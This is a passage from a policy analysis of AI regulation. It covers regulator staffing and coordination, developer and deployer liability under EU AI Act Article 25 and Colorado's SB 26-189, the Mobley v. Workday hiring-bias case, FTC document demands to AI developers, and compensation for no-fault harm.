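Pay makes the shortage worse. In Ireland, two ministers must approve the AI Office's staff numbers and pay. The office can hire consultants and borrow staff from other public bodies, but it is unlikely to match the $1 million salaries Thomas has in mind. He would also borrow staff from developers to help draft rules. These staff would know the technology well, but they would be writing rules for companies they expected to return to.

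These shortages are the best argument for a hub. If 15 authorities each hired four AI specialists, a country would need 60, and those at the railway regulator might have little to do. A central team of 20 could probably handle more cases and would include people with different skills. Each sector regulator would still need at least one person who understood AI well enough to ask the right questions.

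A review for the FCA recommended that the regulator develop AI agents to help supervise firms and look for problems that affect many of them. Such agents could have found the loan flaw across ten banks. But the FCA would need skilled staff to check its own agents too, particularly if they ran on the same model as the banks' assistants.

### Overlap, delay and weak hubs

Businesses complain most about duplicated duties. An EU bank that uses AI for credit scoring has to follow the AI Act, data protection law, consumer credit rules, equality law and its own country's financial regulations. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that these laws "ask incompatible questions of the same system". It also notes that if one regulator requires the bank to monitor for bias and the bank finds some, the finding can be evidence against it under several other laws, which gives the bank a reason to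 look less carefully.

Some of this overlap is easy to reduce. Regulators could accept one incident report in a standard form and share it. Agreements like Ireland's can settle who investigates. Four British regulators, including Ofcom and the FCA, have had a joint forum for several years. Removing all overlap would be a mistake, though. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration over its childcare benefit model, and the tax administration was very unlikely to penalise itself.

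Coordination can also be slow, while a developer can update a model overnight. The best protection against delay is to let each authority act first and consult afterwards. Irish law allows this, and an authority's action remains valid even if the authority ignores a cooperation agreement.

A central body may be easier to capture than fifteen separate ones, because it will deal with the same few developers every week and recruit from them. Sector regulators can become too close to banks or hospitals in the same way. Sending each incident report to more than one authority helps, because a friendly regulator then can't quietly ignore it. Thomas's private board would need this check more than a public agency.

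The Irish AI Office's lack of power over other authorities is harder to defend. The Office might notice from its register that the same model had caused trouble in lending, housing and recruitment, but if one of the responsible authorities did nothing, the Office couldn't make it act. The usual reply is that a central body with powers over sector regulators would end up making their decisions for them while knowing less about their sectors.

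A modest power would avoid most of that danger. The hub could require a regulator to answer a warning publicly within, say, 30 days and give reasons if it decided not to act. Thomas's supervising agency would go further and write a rule itself if the industry body failed to. That power would be too strong for a hub to hold over a banking supervisor, but it suits problems that no sector regulator covers. A hub also needs direct powers over frontier developers, or a partner that has them, as Ireland has in the EU's AI Office. Without them, a hub that traced the loan assistant's flaw to the developer's update could only ask the developer to fix it.

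## Who is responsible when a general model causes harm in one sector?

How the law divides responsibility between a developer and the company that used its model determines whether anyone can make the developer repair the model or pay for the harm. Both have a plausible excuse. In the loan example, the developer can say it knew nothing about the bank's customers, and the bank can say it didn't train the model and couldn't have known how the update would treat gaps in employment.

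This split in knowledge leads to what *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* calls "accountability fragmentation". The paper argues that the bank, as the regulated company, should remain mainly responsible, but that the law should also take account of what others in the chain knew, controlled and could have prevented.

The EU's rules mostly settle who must do what before anything goes wrong. Colorado's fault provision and American discrimination suits settle who pays afterwards.

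### When a user becomes the provider

The EU's AI Act puts the heaviest duties for a high-risk system on its provider. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company takes over those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition expressly covers general-purpose systems. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants therefore has to assess the risks and write the documentation, even though it didn't build the chatbot.

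That company doesn't normally become responsible for the underlying model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidance, discussed in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, gives a rough test for companies that modify a model: whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵, far more than anyone needs to adapt a chatbot for hiring.

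The original provider has to help the new one. Since the 2026 Omnibus, Article 25 has listed adequate technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing as part of that help. But the original provider doesn't have to give any of this if it "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Another paragraph covers suppliers, such as a developer that rents its model to the maker of a hiring tool. The two companies must agree in writing on what information, access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers that publish free, open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. Read literally, the paragraph would require a developer that publishes its model's weights to have a written agreement with every company that downloads them to build a high-risk system, including companies it has never heard of.

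Article 25 divides the work of compliance but gives a rejected applicant no right to damages.

### How Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's SB 26-189 deals with damages directly. Under the Colorado General Assembly's fault provision, both developers and deployers can be liable under the state's discrimination laws, and a court divides the fault between them. Suppose an employer buys a hiring tool and a rejected applicant wins $100,000:

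1. The court asks whether the tool materially influenced the decision and whether the employer used it in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. If not, the developer owes nothing under this provision.
2. The court then compares their conduct. The developer may have ignored signs of age bias in its tests, and the employer may have skipped the monitoring that the instructions called for. Say the court assigns 60% of the fault to the developer and 40% to the employer.
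3. The developer's share is $60,000 and the employer's is $40,000.
4. If the developer is bankrupt, the applicant may get only $40,000, because the act doesn't itself let her collect the whole sum from either company. Existing law might.

An earlier Colorado proposal would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so the applicant could have collected her full damages from whichever company had the money. That would have protected her better, but a small employer might have had to pay for a developer's mistake.

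Developers often write the contracts with their customers, and could use them to make customers pay any damages. The act voids such clauses where the damages result from the developer's part in unlawful discrimination. The clauses remain valid if the customer used the tool for something the developer hadn't intended and the developer had supplied the required documents. Either company can still buy insurance.

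The act's exemption for hospitals doesn't mention the fault provision, so a patient suing over a biased triage tool could apparently still rely on that provision.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He said employers using its platform had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. Workday wasn't the employer, but federal discrimination laws also cover an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants.

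Judge Lin's latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that she held California's discrimination law could apply even to applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly directed its conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses signs such as gaps in employment to flag people with disabilities, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The ruling does not establish that the software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did.

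On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to stop applicants from suing as a group. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each employer chooses which AI features to switch on, so Workday argues that a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. Applicants reported rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features, but also from nearly 500 that hadn't.

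That comparison is weaker than it looks, because most applicants for most jobs get rejected or hear nothing. The useful figure would be how often older applicants succeeded at each group of employers, but the applicants may not have that figure either. Workday says the data given to the applicants' expert didn't include age, and that the expert gave no opinion on causation.

Judge Lin will hear the motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) explains that if Workday wins on the age claim, the applicants in that claim would have to sue individually. Few people could afford to do that over one rejection. The case shows that an old legal idea can bring a vendor to court, but about four years will have passed before the judge decides whether applicants can sue together.

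### A chatbot that ranks applicants

Workday sells software for hiring, but responsibility is harder to place when the software is a general chatbot. Suppose a recruiter pastes 200 applications for an accounting job into a chatbot and asks for the best 20. Half the applicants are over 40, but only three of the chosen 20 are, which would very rarely happen by chance. The recruiter rejects the other 180 applicants without reading their applications. The chatbot's terms of use forbid using it this way.

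| | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Colorado's act, from January 2027 | US federal law, as in *Mobley* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Probably takes on the provider's duties, and must tell applicants about the tool | If the act applies, owes notice, an explanation, correction of false data and human review; can be liable for discrimination either way | Can be liable for age discrimination |
| Chatbot's developer | Keeps its duties for the model, but probably owes the recruiter no help | Owes no documents, and no share of damages under the fault provision | Probably owes nothing, since it never agreed to screen applicants |
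| Main doubt | Whether pasting in applications changes the chatbot's purpose | Whether the exclusion for general chatbots applies | Whether a developer that knew about the use could be an agent |

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, thinks using a general system in a high-risk field would probably count as changing its purpose under the EU AI Act. A recruiter who used a general chatbot for hiring would then have duties they can't fulfil, because they can't document how the developer trained the chatbot and the developer doesn't have to help. Their only safe choice is to stop using it. That is a sensible result, but a recruiter who has never heard of Article 25 of the Act won't know to stop.

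In Colorado, the recruiter can't defend against a discrimination claim by blaming the chatbot. Connecticut has had a similar rule since October 2026, according to Mills. But if the exclusion for general chatbots applies, the recruiter doesn't have to tell the applicants about the chatbot or keep records for three years, and the only evidence might then be one employee's chat history.

If the developer had advertised the chatbot as a quick way to shortlist applicants, Colorado's exclusion wouldn't apply, and the developer could have to provide documents and pay a share of the damages. In Europe, it could hardly argue that it had clearly ruled out that use. The claim that it acted as an agent would also be stronger, although advertising alone might not be enough to prove it.

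A developer's terms might also forbid using its model for hiring, while the developer knows that thousands of customers ignore them. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk uses, but wouldn't let them rely on that exclusion if they had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had marketed their product for that use, or had known about the use and accepted it. That seems right, and a legislature could go slightly further by requiring reasonable efforts to enforce the terms. For example, the chatbot could display a warning when someone uploads a stack of job applications, which wouldn't require the developer's staff to read them.

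### What has to reach the deployer

Even a careful employer that buys a proper hiring tool depends on others for information. It needs to know at least:

- what the tool is for, and when not to use it
- what kinds of data went into training it
- how it is known to fail, and how accurate it is for different groups of people
- how to monitor it and review its results
- which version of which model it runs on, and when that changes

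Colorado requires developers to supply most of this, but its list doesn't specifically mention accuracy for different groups. Documents also can't replace the employer's own checks. Sellers cites Stanford research that found a hiring tool can pass a bias audit overall while systematically screening out Black applicants.

The information may have to pass through several companies. Schnurr gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. If another company builds a hiring tool on Copilot, Article 25 appears to require it to make an agreement with each supplier, but it may have no contract with OpenAI. In a longer chain, it may not even know who all the suppliers are. Schnurr therefore wants each company to pass the information to the next one it already has a contract with, in this case from OpenAI to Microsoft and then to the maker of the hiring tool.

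Colorado's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), took a similar approach. It would require a "midstream developer" that builds someone else's technology into its own product to obtain the original developer's documents and pass them on. But the original developer would have to write those documents only if it marketed or supplied its technology for consequential decisions. A company that builds a hiring tool on a general language model may therefore have no documents to pass on.

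Trade secrets are another obstacle. Colorado lets a developer withhold them if it tells the deployer it has done so. The August draft would also require the developer to cite its legal grounds and supply enough information in some other form. Schnurr suggests that suppliers could show their most sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted outside checker instead of customers. However, Article 25 requires suppliers to help the maker of the high-risk system, so it isn't clear that showing the material to a regulator would be enough.

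The same dispute arises between deployers and applicants. Crenshaw objects to Colorado's October draft because it would let people obtain their own scores, which he fears could help someone work out how a credit or fraud model operates. He would rather disclose only the categories of data behind the score. That could protect a fraud model, but an applicant who learns only that a tool used her "employment history" can't tell whether it ranked her near the top or the bottom.

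Updates can make a model's documentation out of date. Colorado requires developers to tell deployers about important updates "within a reasonable time", which doesn't have to be before the update. The bank in the loan example might therefore find out only after refusing loans to dozens of people. If the developer had never marketed the model for lending, the developer might not have to tell the bank at all.

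Stricter duties could make this worse, because a developer can avoid many of them by forbidding high-risk uses. Schnurr worries that suppliers will withdraw from fields such as medicine if they can't tell how much they have to disclose. His paper is part of a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, all of which might benefit from narrower duties, but the worry is reasonable. Developers could reduce the burden of disclosure by publishing answers to common questions once per model version. The EU's AI Office can also publish standard contract terms, which would help small companies that can't negotiate with a frontier developer, though nobody would have to use them.

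### The FTC's demands

California sued OpenAI under general state laws, and the federal government is likewise using an older law to investigate developers. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says each demand was more than 50 pages long and also covered safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

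The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. The FTC therefore wants marketing material as well as incident records. If a company advertised strong safeguards and its records show they often failed, the advertising may have been deceptive.

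The same law could apply to a hiring tool. If a developer told employers that its tool was free of bias after its own tests had found bias, the FTC could challenge the claim without proving which applicants had lost jobs because of the tool. That would avoid the causation problem Mobley faces.

But the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this broad ban, and an order to stop making false claims wouldn't compensate a rejected applicant. A developer that promises very little is also harder to accuse of deception. The FTC uses the demands only to collect evidence, and it can send one to either company even if that company hasn't broken the law.

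### Agents that work across several sectors

Suppose a haulage company tells an AI agent to staff a new depot. The agent searches the web for information about applicants, ranks them, orders credit checks and decides who gets a company flat. It confuses one applicant with a convicted thief of the same name, so she gets neither the job nor the flat. The employment and housing regulators might each see only the part of the problem that falls within their own sector.

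The manager set a goal and left the agent to choose the steps, which could have included bringing in other agents. "Intended use" is a poor way to divide responsibility here, because the manager never asked for credit checks and the developer may never have advertised them. Under Colorado's act, the developer could argue that it owes nothing for a use it didn't intend, but the haulage company couldn't use the agent's choices as a defence, so it would probably have to pay for everything.

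European law has a different difficulty. The search engine that returned the thief's record supplied a service to a high-risk system, but the agent connected to it only while doing the task. Schnurr points out that the search company may not know about the connection, so it can hardly sign an agreement about it. The open-source exemption probably doesn't apply, because a free website isn't usually open source. Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, because otherwise almost any website could become a supplier.

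It seems fairest to hold the haulage company responsible to the applicant, since it set the goal and benefits from the work, and to let it recover money from the agent's developer if the developer was at fault. The developer should have to make the agent record each step and source, and to let customers forbid steps such as credit checks. A written explanation from the agent isn't a good substitute for those records. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* warns that a language model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible without having any necessary connection with the truth.

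### When nobody is at fault

A model can cause harm even when everyone has been careful. Suppose a developer tests its model properly and a hospital tests the triage tool built on it, but the tool misses a rare combination of symptoms and a patient dies. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* notes that legal responsibility for a machine's failure usually depends on whether someone could have foreseen the risk and taken precautions. Dividing liability according to fault doesn't help the patient's family if neither the developer nor the hospital was at fault.

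Discrimination law partly avoids this problem, because a hiring practice can be unlawful even if nobody meant to discriminate. Product liability can also make a manufacturer pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. Colorado's act leaves existing product liability law in place, though American courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In either place, the family would still have to show a defect, and a tool that misses one very rare case may not be defective.

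A legislature could make the hospital pay whether or not it was careless. The hospital could insure against this, and would have a strong reason to demand better information from the developer. But it might also stop using a tool that saves more patients than it harms. A compensation fund would avoid that. The United States already pays for some vaccine injuries through a fund financed by a tax on each dose, and a small charge on medical AI could finance a similar one. The charge should be higher for tools with worse records, so that developers still have a reason to improve them. A fund makes less sense for hiring and lending, where the company can often correct the mistake by reconsidering the application.
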